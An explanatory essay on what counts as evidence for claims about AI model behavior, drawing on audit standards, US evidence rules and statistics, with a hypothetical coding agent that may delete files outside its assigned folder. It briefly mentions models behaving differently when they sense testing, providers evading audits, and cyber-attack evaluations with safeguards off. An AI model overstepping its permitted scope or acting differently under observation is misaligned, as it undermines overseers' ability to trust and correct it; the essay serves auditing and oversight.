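# What Counts as Admissible Evidence for a Claim About an AI Model's Behavior

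## How auditors, courts and scientists judge evidence

A behavioral claim about an AI model states what the model does, can do or will not do under stated conditions. Developers make such claims when they release or sell a model. Customers, regulators and journalists make them too, often after something has gone wrong. Somebody then has to accept or reject the claim, and three professions had rules of evidence for similar decisions well before language models existed. Financial auditors decide whether a company's records support its published accounts. Courts decide what a jury may hear and which party wins. Scientists decide whether a reported result holds up. People who argue about AI now borrow freely from all three, sometimes combining rules that conflict.

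In court, evidence is admissible if whoever decides the case may consider it, and its weight is how much it should influence the decision. Auditors and scientists do not formally admit evidence, but they also exclude some material before weighing the rest.

### Transcripts, configurations and harnesses

Most evidence about a model's behavior consists of transcripts. A transcript records a conversation or a run (one execution of a test on a model). It contains the model's input and output text and any tool calls, which are the model's instructions to other software, such as a command to open or delete a file. A model that works through a task by making a series of tool calls is an agent.

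A product name isn't enough to identify the model that produced a transcript. Developers update the version behind a name, and the same version behaves differently under different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before the user's first message), settings, tools and safeguards. The exact combination of version and these conditions is called the configuration. A test result applies to the configuration that was tested, and anyone who applies it to another needs to justify doing so.

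The harness is the software that feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools, and records and scores what it does. Ordinary design choices in the harness can distort a result. If it stops every run after twenty steps, the result doesn't show what the agent would have done next. If it logs the agent's commands but not their effects, the transcript may omit a deletion made by a script the agent started.

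Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent does not delete files outside its assigned folder, and offers as evidence 40 transcripts that nobody suspects are forged. In each one, the agent completes a programming task without changing anything outside the folder.

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the surrounding software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can get different answers. Operators can turn the randomness down, but small numerical differences between computations can still change the output. In an agent the differences accumulate, because an early choice, such as whether to list a folder's contents or guess them, changes what the model reads next and so every step after that.

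An authentic transcript of a deletion outside the folder would prove that the agent can do this, but one clean transcript is very little evidence that it never does. An agent that made such deletions in one run out of twenty would still produce a clean transcript 95 percent of the time, and would get through 40 independent runs without one of these deletions about 13 percent of the time (0.95^40).

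### What an auditor needs

Auditors of company accounts follow written standards on evidence. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets the rules in *AS 1105*. Many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500, and Britain's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the UK edition, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020). These standards were written with ledgers and invoices in mind, so applying them to AI is an analogy. The analogy is fairly close because in both settings an outsider has to form a view from records that mostly come from the party under examination.

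Both standards require evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is of better quality. Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, meaning its relevance to the point at issue and its reliability. Gathering more of the same evidence "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence", in the PCAOB's words (the UK text has the milder "may not"). For example, if the developer's harness cannot detect a deletion by a script, 4,000 transcripts from it are no better on that point than 40.

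Reliability depends heavily on the source, and the two standards rank sources in much the same way:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives second-hand.
- An original document is more reliable than a copy or a conversion, whose value depends on the controls over the copying.
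- The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

The FRC also ranks written evidence above oral evidence. It treats the whole ranking as generalizations with important exceptions, since an independent source may not know much about the matter.

The 40 transcripts are weak evidence by this standard because the developer produced them, its staff chose which ones to hand over, and the auditor probably receives an export rather than the harness's original log. These weaknesses don't rule the transcripts out, but AS 1105 requires an auditor who relies on company-produced information to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over both, and to check that it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

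The example is weakest on completeness. An auditor may examine every item in a population, draw a sample, or pick out particular items, such as ones that look suspicious, but the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the entire population. So an auditor would first ask how the 40 transcripts were selected. If the developer made only 40 runs and handed over all of them, they are a small but complete test. If it hand-picked them from 9,000, they support claims about those 40 runs but not about the other 8,960.

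Checking the entries that a record contains is not relevant to whether any are missing. The FRC explains that if an auditor suspects a company has left debts off its books, checking the recorded debts will not help; the auditor needs to look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Similarly, reading the agent's transcripts for deletions will turn up only those the harness recorded. To find the others, the auditor would compare the disk's contents before and after each run and trace any missing file back to whatever removed it.

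Several smaller auditing rules apply to AI models with little adjustment. Asking the company's staff is useful but never enough by itself to show that a control works, so if an engineer says the agent has no access to other folders, the auditor should also test that. Watching a procedure in operation provides evidence only about that moment, and both standards warn that people may act differently when observed. The accountants' example is a warehouse stock count, but the warning applies at least as well to a model that can tell when it is being tested. If two pieces of evidence conflict, say the 40 transcripts and one customer's report of a lost folder, the auditor must investigate further rather than side with the larger number. Under the UK standard, even a refusal can be evidence, so an auditor can take into account a developer's refusal to disclose how many runs it made.

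The standards are also changing, mainly because so much evidence is now electronic. The WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) reports that, for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, US auditors must evaluate electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to them. They must understand where the information came from, and test either whether the company modified it or the controls that would prevent this. The AI counterpart would be usage logs that a developer received from a customer or cloud provider and passed on to the auditor.

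ISA 500 is under revision. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which issues the standard, released a draft on August 5, 2026, and is taking comments until December 15 (IAASB, 2026). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final text, so the existing standard still applies for now. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard setter, the AUASB, summarizes the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which they now need only consider. The draft lists five attributes of reliability (accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility) and lets the auditor decide which of them matter in the circumstances. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied some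 procedure to it. Under that definition, the developer's 40 files are not yet evidence. The PCAOB's current definition is broader and includes all the information that an auditor uses in reaching a conclusion.

### What a court needs

In court, a judge first decides whether an item of evidence is admissible. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how much weight to give it. The details below come from the US federal courts.

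Suppose a customer sues the developer, claiming that the agent wiped a folder of business records one afternoon in March. The developer offers its 40 transcripts in defense. The court first asks whether they are relevant, meaning whether they have some tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This standard is low, and 40 clean runs on other machines may well meet it, because they make the customer's story slightly less likely. A log from that afternoon would be much stronger evidence.

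The developer must next authenticate the transcripts by offering enough evidence to support a finding that they are what it says they are. An engineer who made the runs and kept the files could testify to that. Reliability is a separate, harder requirement that applies if an expert wants to tell the jury what the 40 runs prove. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that the method is sound. A draft Rule 707, still under study, would extend that test to AI output offered without an expert.

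Judges decide most of the preliminary facts on which admission depends, which fall under Rule 104, by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The same standard applies to the verdict in most civil cases, so a customer with the burden of proof wins if the jury finds it more likely than not that the agent deleted the records. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

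Rule 104 has two standards. Part (a) covers preliminary questions in general, such as whether a witness is qualified. The judge decides these and may consider almost any material, including material the jury could never see. The text does not state how sure the judge must be, but the Supreme Court set the standard at a preponderance of the evidence in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). Part (b) covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a remark offered to prove a listener's state of mind, which matters only if the listener heard it. For such facts, the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find them more likely true than not, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988).

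The choice between the two standards could affect whether the developer's transcripts are admitted. The transcripts are relevant to the lawsuit only if they came from a configuration like the one the customer was using. A judge who sees only a 40 percent chance of a match could still admit them under part (b) if a reasonable jury could find that the configurations match. Under part (a), the judge would exclude them.

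Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee responsible for these rules, reports that some courts have applied the easier test to requirements that belong under the stricter one. Many treated the reliability of expert testimony as a matter of weight for the jury, when the judge should have settled it first, and that mistake led to an amendment of Rule 702 in 2023. The committee now proposes to amend Rule 104 as well, in the Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026). Part (a) would gain a sentence requiring the party that offers the evidence to establish preliminary facts by a preponderance, unless another rule provides otherwise. Part (b) would no longer have a special category for evidence whose relevance depends on another fact, on the ground that nearly all relevance depends on some other fact. The test for all questions of relevance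 would be whether the jury could reasonably find that the evidence makes a fact of consequence more or less probable.

The change would be modest for the 40 transcripts. The match between configurations would be argued as part of ordinary relevance, without a separate label, and the standard would stay low. The old text still applies because the comment period runs from August 14, 2026 to February 15, 2027, according to the U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

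Courts apply a lower standard to whether a document is genuine than to whether an expert's method works. According to the committee's note to the draft, the lower standard applies where jurors can decide the disputed fact as well as the judge can, with little risk that the evidence will mislead them. Jurors can decide whether to believe an engineer who says "these are my files", but they are much less able to spot a flaw in a statistical argument.

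### What a scientist needs

Standards of evidence vary considerably across scientific fields, but researchers broadly expect a method that others could repeat, an estimate of the possible error, and enough disclosure for critics to find mistakes. For the coding agent, this would mean publishing the tasks, the configuration, the harness, the definition of a deletion and the results of every run, including aborted ones. A scientist might first ask whether the harness would have caught a deletion if one had occurred in these runs, and whether the developer would have disclosed it.

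Suppose a tester runs an agent 100 times and sees 10 deletions. The best estimate of the agent's true deletion rate is 10 percent, but another 100 runs would probably give a slightly different number. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that accounts for this chance variation. Here, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 5 to 18 percent. If a tester computes 95 percent intervals in many tests, about 95 percent of them will contain the true rate.

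When there are no deletions, the useful figure is the upper bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence. For 40 clean runs, it is about 7 percent at 95 percent confidence, because an agent that failed in 7.2 percent of its runs would have only a 5 percent chance of producing 40 clean ones in a row. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble the use in question, that nobody selected them for being clean, and that the scoring is right. The interval does not show whether these assumptions hold.

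Scoring errors are either false positives or false negatives. A false positive is a report of a behavior that did not occur, as when a program that scans the transcripts attributes the harness's removal of temporary files to the agent. A false negative is a failure to detect a behavior that did occur, as when the agent deletes a file and the scan misses it. A whole test can also produce a false negative. If the developer approves any agent with 40 clean runs, an agent that misbehaves once in every hundred runs will pass about 67 percent of the time.

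Lawyers and statisticians can easily misunderstand each other about how certain a finding is. A 95 percent confidence level describes how often a method's intervals would contain the true value over many uses. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 percent chance of being true, and no formula converts it into a preponderance of the evidence, which is a judgment about one disputed fact based on everything the court has heard. A result too uncertain for a journal may still be enough, combined with other evidence, to decide a civil case.

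### Why the standards differ

The customer and the developer need an answer, so the court must decide on the evidence it has rather than wait for better data. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. The court can also admit fairly weak evidence, because the opposing party is there to challenge it and has every reason to do so.

Readers of an audit opinion have no opposing party to challenge the evidence for them, as there is in court. Lenders and investors rely on the opinion without meeting the company's staff or seeing its records, so the auditor has to challenge the evidence before signing. This is much of the reason audit standards treat internal, indirect and copied evidence with suspicion. It is also why an auditor who cannot get enough evidence should say so and withhold a clean opinion, an option that a court does not have.

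Scientists can wait for more evidence, and often should. "Not established" is a respectable finding, and researchers can correct a mistaken result at any time. Waiting is less helpful to a company that has to decide within days whether to install an AI agent.

Some of these differences can be expressed statistically. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Such a test starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, which is rejected only if the data would be too unlikely if it were true. The threshold for "too unlikely" is a choice, and it sets how often the test will reject a correct presumption. Cen and Alur point out that the presumption is also a choice. An auditor can presume that a system complies and look for proof that it does not, or presume that it does not comply and require the developer to prove that it does. They compare this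 to a legal presumption and the burden of proof that goes with it.

The same 40 transcripts lead to different decisions depending on the starting presumption. If we presume that the agent stays in its folder, 40 clean runs give no reason to abandon that presumption, so the decision favors the developer. If we presume that the agent strays in at least one run in a hundred, the decision goes against the developer, because an agent that strays in exactly one run in a hundred would still produce 40 clean runs about 67 percent of the time, which is far too often to reject the presumption.

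Statistics cannot determine which presumption is right, because the choice depends on who should bear the harm from a mistake. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, argued that developers should have to prove that their AI systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. The agency also warned that requiring certification before release may reduce competition, because large companies can absorb the expense more easily than new ones. A private buyer of the coding agent has to assign the burden without an agency's help, by weighing the harm of losing a folder against the disadvantage of working without the agent.

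## Stating the claim so that evidence can settle it

Deciding who bears the burden of proof helps little if the two sides mean different things by the claim. "The agent does not delete files outside its assigned folder" could mean that it never has, that it rarely does, that it does so less often than the previous version, or that an instruction prevents it. Each reading requires different evidence, and the developer's 40 transcripts are far more useful for testing some readings than others.

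*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reduces the check to three questions: what is the claim, what did the testers measure, and do the two match? The brief also distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly (arithmetic accuracy), from a construct, which they cannot (intelligence). For example, deleting a file outside the folder is a criterion, but being "careful with files" is a construct, which testers can measure only after choosing the acts that will stand for it. Companies often skip that step, testing a model on multiple-choice science questions and then advertising its "reasoning".

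### Five forms of claim

Existence claims, such as "this agent has deleted a file outside its folder", are the easiest to prove. One authentic transcript is enough, even if every other run is clean, and it also refutes the claim that the agent never does this. It can't establish how often this happens, because it could have come from an agent that does it every second run or one that does it once in a million runs. Refuting an existence claim is much harder, because it requires either showing that the transcript is forged, misread or from another configuration, or searching a complete record of everything the agent has done.

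A rate claim ("it does this in 2 percent of tasks") needs the number of attempts, a rule for what counts as a deletion, and a sample of tasks like the ones the claim is about. An agent's rate on short programming exercises may differ greatly from its rate on overnight jobs on a company server. If the sample comes from the same kind of task, a confidence interval that excludes 2 percent refutes the claim. For example, ten deletions in 100 runs would refute it, because the whole interval lies above 2 percent.

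The same result can be strong evidence that a model can do something and weak evidence of how often it succeeds. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, and the three successes showed that a model could. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Readers can also mistake evidence that a model can do something for a success rate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges "at least once". That doesn't mean it succeeded in 91 percent of its attempts, because a model could earn the same score while failing most of them.

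A claim that a model doesn't do something can either set a bound on how often it happens or rule it out entirely. A bound such as "less than once in 10,000 tasks" needs roughly 30,000 clean runs to support it with 95 percent confidence. The developer's 40 clean runs leave an upper bound about 700 times too high. How much a single deletion counts against the bound depends on the number of runs. At a true rate of one in 10,000, a 100-run test would produce a deletion only about 1 percent of the time, so a deletion there is strong evidence against the claim, while one in 20,000 runs is consistent with it. No number of runs can prove the stronger claims "never" and "cannot." A developer who wants to say "cannot" would do better to have the operating system deny the agent access to other folders, and then offer evidence about those permissions.

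To support a comparison ("less than the last version"), testers need to run both versions on the same tasks, in the same harness, with the same limits on time and computing. A comparison can still be correct despite some errors that would make a measured rate wrong. For example, a harness that misses half of each version's deletions will still tend to rank the two correctly. But a comparison doesn't show whether either rate is acceptable. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the claim is unproven, and if the whole interval favors the older version, the claim is refuted.

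In Irregular's comparison, GPT-6 Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that require finding unknown flaws in real systems. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent at the Easy level, from 15 to 30 percent at Medium and from 17 to 39 percent at Hard, but neither model solved an Elite challenge. The older model's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard, which may be chance or may mean that the difficulty labels don't match what models find difficult.

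The fifth form of claim explains the agent's behavior by naming a cause or a disposition (a lasting tendency), and testing it requires an experiment. If the developer says that its agent stays in the folder because of a line in the system prompt, somebody has to run the agent with and without that line, keeping everything else fixed. The explanation fails if the agent behaves the same way in both sets of runs and there are enough runs to reveal a difference. The agent's own account of why it acted cannot replace the experiment, because it is more output from the same model. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a paper of this kind, which found that the phrasing of a user's input affects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Explaining a single incident is harder because investigators cannot replay it exactly. They can only recreate similar conditions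 and remove the suspected causes one at a time.

Explaining an agent's behavior by a disposition ("it deletes files because it tends to tidy up whatever it thinks is unused") also makes a claim about what the agent would do in many other situations, including untested ones. Testers therefore need to vary the situation as well as repeat it. The claim fails if the tendency disappears when they change details that should not matter, such as the folder's name.

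### When the claim is "safe enough"

Many of the claims that matter most to buyers and regulators fit none of these forms. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as a model's score on a test, from normative ones, such as that the model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose ones.) The paper treats a claim as normative if a study's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses the study's numbers to argue that a model should be released, that it has or hasn't crossed a danger threshold, or that its safeguards suffice.

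They describe five common types of safety claim and what an outsider would need to check each one:

| Type | Example | Needed to check it | Often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a public test set | Prompts, grading protocol, rubric, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% | Training settings, the reward model that scored answers in training, evaluation software, original model | Reward model and evaluation software |
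| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no added help with weapons of mass destruction above a threshold | Protocol, threshold and its rationale, scope of the test | Protocol and rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards) | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, rubric, model version | Jailbreaks and rubric |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

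The refusal figures are rates, the toxicity figure is a comparison that includes a causal claim, and the red-team finding is a bound. A claim of "low risk" can't be tested until someone specifies how low the risk is and for whom. The remedy is to split a normative claim into a descriptive part and a standard. For example, a tester can investigate the claim "fewer than one stray deletion in 1,000 tasks." "One in 1,000 is acceptable for a company with nightly backups" is a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, and people can reject it even if they accept the test result.

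Vishwarupe and colleagues mainly object to what they call an evidential inversion, where the more consequential a claim is, the less an outsider can reproduce it. In their ranking, results on standard image-recognition tests come with code, model weights and a fixed test set. Safety scores often come as a summary statistic, red-team findings as prose without a protocol, and conclusions about systemic risk with almost no traceable method. The ranking is their own assessment. It draws on company transparency indexes, including one with an average score of 40 out of 100, but such scores cannot show which individual claims an outsider could check.

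*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026), one of two small audits that have counted claims directly, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It used a six-field rubric to test whether a reader could reproduce each claim using only the information released with it. About 13 of the claims (21 percent) were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test protocol was incomplete, or outsiders lacked access to the setting in which the developer ran the evaluation. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true, and the exact percentage shouldn't carry much weight because the sample is small and the rubric is custom.

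Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* is a better check on the inversion argument because its audit separates safety claims from the rest. Of 412 claims in model cards (the summaries that developers publish with their models) and benchmark reports, 38.1 percent were well supported, compared with 26.3 percent of the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues would predict the lower figure for safety claims, but the comparison does not show whether those claims become less well supported as more depends on them.

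*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) lists trade secrets, privacy and security as developers' usual reasons for withholding material. The security reason is strongest for the claims at the bottom of the inversion ranking, since a full set of prompts for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself help someone build one. Some of the inversion therefore results from withholding dangerous material, and a rule requiring full publication would be a bad one.

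Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this. They propose confidential review by qualified outsiders, as already happens with classified research and unpatched software flaws. Where even that is impossible, they propose making a weaker claim. That seems right, but Chaudhury's findings suggest that secrecy explains only part of the problem. Ambiguous wording doesn't protect secrets, and a developer can usually state the model version, the number of runs and the failure threshold without publishing dangerous prompts. Careful people also get the wording wrong. In a sample submission that Vishwarupe and colleagues invented to illustrate their scheme, they wrote that training "reduces" a refusal rate from 71 to 94 percent, which is an increase.

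### What the Zero Energy result supports

People can draw many different claims from one result, as a recent test of hacking ability shows. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier networks of this kind, but not in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

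The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login credentials, but the institute says they effectively started with an attacker's foothold.

The evidence firmly supports the existence claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can find and follow an unplanted route through a hardened simulated network, starting from that foothold, with its safeguards off and without human help. The model succeeded in all 12 independent runs, so its success rate on this network is at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The runs don't measure how often it would succeed on other networks.

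The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol holds for the conditions of the test, but it does not show that Sol is incapable of the attack. The institute acknowledges that more time, more computing or different prompts might have changed the outcome. The two Astra models differed in speed and cost rather than success. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives median times of 15.4 hours for the newer model and 42.6 for the older, at median costs of $168 and $429. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run, so it proves only that the model can be that quick.

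Several other claims get no support from the result:

- That the model can break into such a network from outside. The setup error removed much of that part of the test, and the institute plans to test outside and inside starting points separately.
- That it can avoid detection, keep its access or do serious damage on a defended network.
- That a member of the public could do this with the released product, which has safeguards. The institute tested a version from before the release.
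- That OpenAI's models are better at this than other companies', since the institute has yet to test those on Zero Energy.

The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the model can do under the tested conditions, because further effort could only reveal more ability. But the 12 successes are not a floor for performance against active defenders, who might stop some attacks.

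The institute also says that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems or, given only a high-level goal, devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A test on a single simulated network cannot establish the first ability. It is good evidence of the second, with some doubt over "end-to-end" because the models did not start outside the network. That doubt matters less for a decision to tighten safeguards than it would for a claim that the models are safe. A rating that is too high would burden OpenAI and its customers with unnecessary precautions, but one that is too low could put a dangerous tool into general use.

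### Rewriting the file-deletion claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues would require every safety claim to come with a scope statement covering the system tested, the test environment, the components in use (including scoring and monitoring) and the remaining uncertainty. Applied to the coding agent, that list soon exposes gaps. The original sentence gives no version and no kind of task. It leaves open whether overwriting a file counts as deletion, whether a script's deletions count as the agent's, and what happens if the user asked for the file to go. A testable version might read:

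> Version 4.2 of the agent deletes, overwrites or moves a file outside its assigned folder without being asked by the user in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. It runs with the system prompt, tools and permissions that customers receive. The tasks are a random sample of customers' programming tasks from January to March, run on copies of their systems. The count includes deletions by scripts the agent starts. Testers compare the disk before and after every run, including runs that crash, and report the result at 95 percent confidence.

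The 40 transcripts neither establish nor refute this claim. About 3,000 runs without a stray deletion would establish it. One stray deletion in 3,000 runs would leave it unsettled. Ten would refute it, because an agent right at the limit would make ten or more in only about one such test in a thousand. The customer with the missing folder is making a different claim, that this agent deleted those files on one afternoon in March, and can prove it even if the developer's rate is correct.

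The developer should settle the claim's wording before the runs begin. Otherwise its staff can read the transcripts and then choose a definition of "delete" that excludes unfavorable results.

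## Tracing transcripts to the system that produced them

Once the wording is settled, the auditor has to find out whether the evidence concerns version 4.2. A file that shows an agent fixing a bug could have come from version 4.1 or from a copy with extra safeguards, or an employee could have written or edited it by hand. A transcript's provenance is the documentation that shows which system and person produced it, and when. Without provenance, even an accurate transcript can't support a claim about a particular configuration.

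### What to record

The record should identify the whole configuration, including the agent's permissions, and give the date and time of the run. It should also include the full input, which is often much longer than what the user typed. The software may have added earlier messages, saved facts about the user, web pages or file contents, and it may have cut older text to make room. Suppose a transcript shows the agent deleting a folder after the request "clean up the project". If the agent had just opened a file containing the line "delete the old backups", it may have been acting on that line, and a transcript without the file's contents would mislead readers.

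The record should also include the sampling settings: the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the length limit, and the random seed, if there is one. For an agent, it should include every tool call with its result, and every error and timeout. Each record should also include who made the run, which account they used, and a sequential run number, so that readers can tell if a run is missing.

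In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that keeps most of this information. It uses language models to draft safety analyses of engineered systems. For each run, it saves the software version, model, temperature, seed and starting command. For each model call, it logs the time, settings, text length, any error, and digital fingerprints (hashes, explained below) of the prompt and response. The team chose these fields by running a hazard analysis on the tool itself, which identified dangers such as unlogged calls.

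By default, the tool stores only fingerprints of prompts and responses. This protects confidential text, but an auditor can read a disputed response only if someone else kept a copy. The model field doesn't prove which model answered, because a client program can record only the model it requested or the model name it received in reply.

### From screenshots to watched runs

Transcripts reach an auditor in several forms. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

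| Form of record | What it supports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A screen, or an image editor, displayed this text | The system prompt, earlier messages, settings, and edits to the page before the capture |
| Exported chat | The visible conversation | Hidden instructions, retrieved documents, discarded replies, and edits to the file |
| Provider's log | Inputs, outputs, times and versions, as the provider's servers recorded them | Whatever the logging skipped, and deletions or changes by the provider's staff |
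| Hashed or signed log | The same, plus proof against later changes | Errors and edits before the hashing, and runs that never entered the log |
| Run the auditor watched or performed | The input, the settings and the result, at first hand | A different model behind the same name, special treatment of the auditor's account, and behavior at other times |

This ranking holds only if everything else is equal. A provider's log is normally better evidence than a customer's export, but in a lawsuit against the provider, the provider may have a reason to alter it. Two weaker records held by parties with opposing interests can be better evidence than one stronger record. If the customer's disk log and the provider's server log show the same command at the same second, a forger would have needed to alter both.

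A screenshot can still be a good reason to investigate. Anyone who receives one should ask for the conversation's identifier and approximate time, which may let the provider find the log before it expires.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. For the coding agent, the procedure would go like this:

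1. When a run ends, the harness computes the hash of the transcript.
2. The developer sends the hash to an outsider, who notes when it arrived. The transcript itself can stay secret.
3. Months later, the developer gives the auditor the transcript.
4. The auditor computes the hash again and compares it with the outsider's copy.

If the two values match, the file hasn't changed since step 1. Altering a single comma would change the value completely, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct another file with the same value. Step 2 matters because a developer that keeps both the transcripts and the hashes can edit a transcript, compute a new hash and present a matching pair.

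The hash does not prove that the transcript is accurate. If the harness failed to record a deletion by a script, or an employee removed a line before the transcript was hashed, the hash will still match the incomplete transcript. The hashes also don't prove that the set of transcripts is complete, because 40 transcripts with valid hashes could be all of the runs or 40 out of 9,000.

Developers can partly close that gap by chaining the records, so that each one includes the hash of the one before. Removing a record from the middle then breaks the chain. A chain doesn't reveal runs that bypassed the log, or records dropped from the end before anybody outside received the latest hash.

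A digital signature links a file to its signer. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. If providers signed their models' responses, a customer could no longer pass off an invented response as real. But a signature on a log doesn't show that the log is complete.

Removing a user's name to protect privacy changes the file, so the redacted transcript no longer matches the original hash. Someone both sides trust then has to keep the original, check its hash and confirm that the redaction removed only what it should have.

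### Checking which model an API serves

Even auditors who run the model themselves usually do so through an API, which lets their program send requests to another company's model. The response includes a model name, but this is only a label that the server attached. The provider could be serving a compressed version to save money, sending some requests to a cheaper model, or adding its own instructions. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because models often answer incorrectly.

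A statistical test can help if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the model to compare, as with models whose weights anyone can download. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and the copy, with the same settings, and collects several responses from each. A program then measures whether responses from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble responses from the other source. It shuffles the source labels many times and repeats the measurement to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the original difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

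Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten responses per prompt, its median power was 77.4 percent, so it detected the typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave responses that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. Even if the test wrongly flags one matching service in twenty, chance would explain only one or two of the 11. The other nine or ten aren't necessarily dishonest, since different software or numerical precision can also change the outputs. Whatever the cause, a safety result for Meta's weights doesn't automatically apply to a service that behaves differently.

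Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the test misses some alterations and a provider can try to beat it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests based only on output text are unreliable at detecting subtle changes and providers that mix two models. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to each fragment of text did better, but many APIs don't return them. A provider that recognizes an audit could also send just those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed their *Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid being recognized as an audit. It needs only one API response to each prompt, so the queries look like ordinary use. The auditor generates many responses to the same prompt on the trusted copy, scores them numerically, and finds where the API's response ranks among them. If the models are the same,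 the ranks should be evenly distributed over many prompts.

None of this works directly for a closed model, because only the provider has the weights. The auditor can save a set of responses and test later whether the service has changed, but can't show that the service was running the named model to begin with. To show that, the auditor needs access to the provider's servers or a signed statement from secure hardware about which software and weights it loaded. A test in December also can't show which model answered a customer in March or, if the provider has since retired that model, how it behaved.

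### Authentication in US courts

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for authenticating evidence in federal court and lists examples of what meets it. A witness who knows the item can identify it. Distinctive characteristics can also be enough, such as details in a chat that only its supposed author would know. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can describe the process or system that produced the item and show that it "produces an accurate result".

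Rule 902 lets a party replace the live witness with a written certificate from a qualified person, after giving the other side notice and a chance to object. Paragraph 13 covers records generated by an electronic process or system, so it would suit the harness's log. Paragraph 14 covers data copied from a device or file, such as an image of the customer's disk, and the certifier usually relies on matching hashes. A certificate under paragraph 14 establishes that the copy is exact, but not that the original's contents are true.

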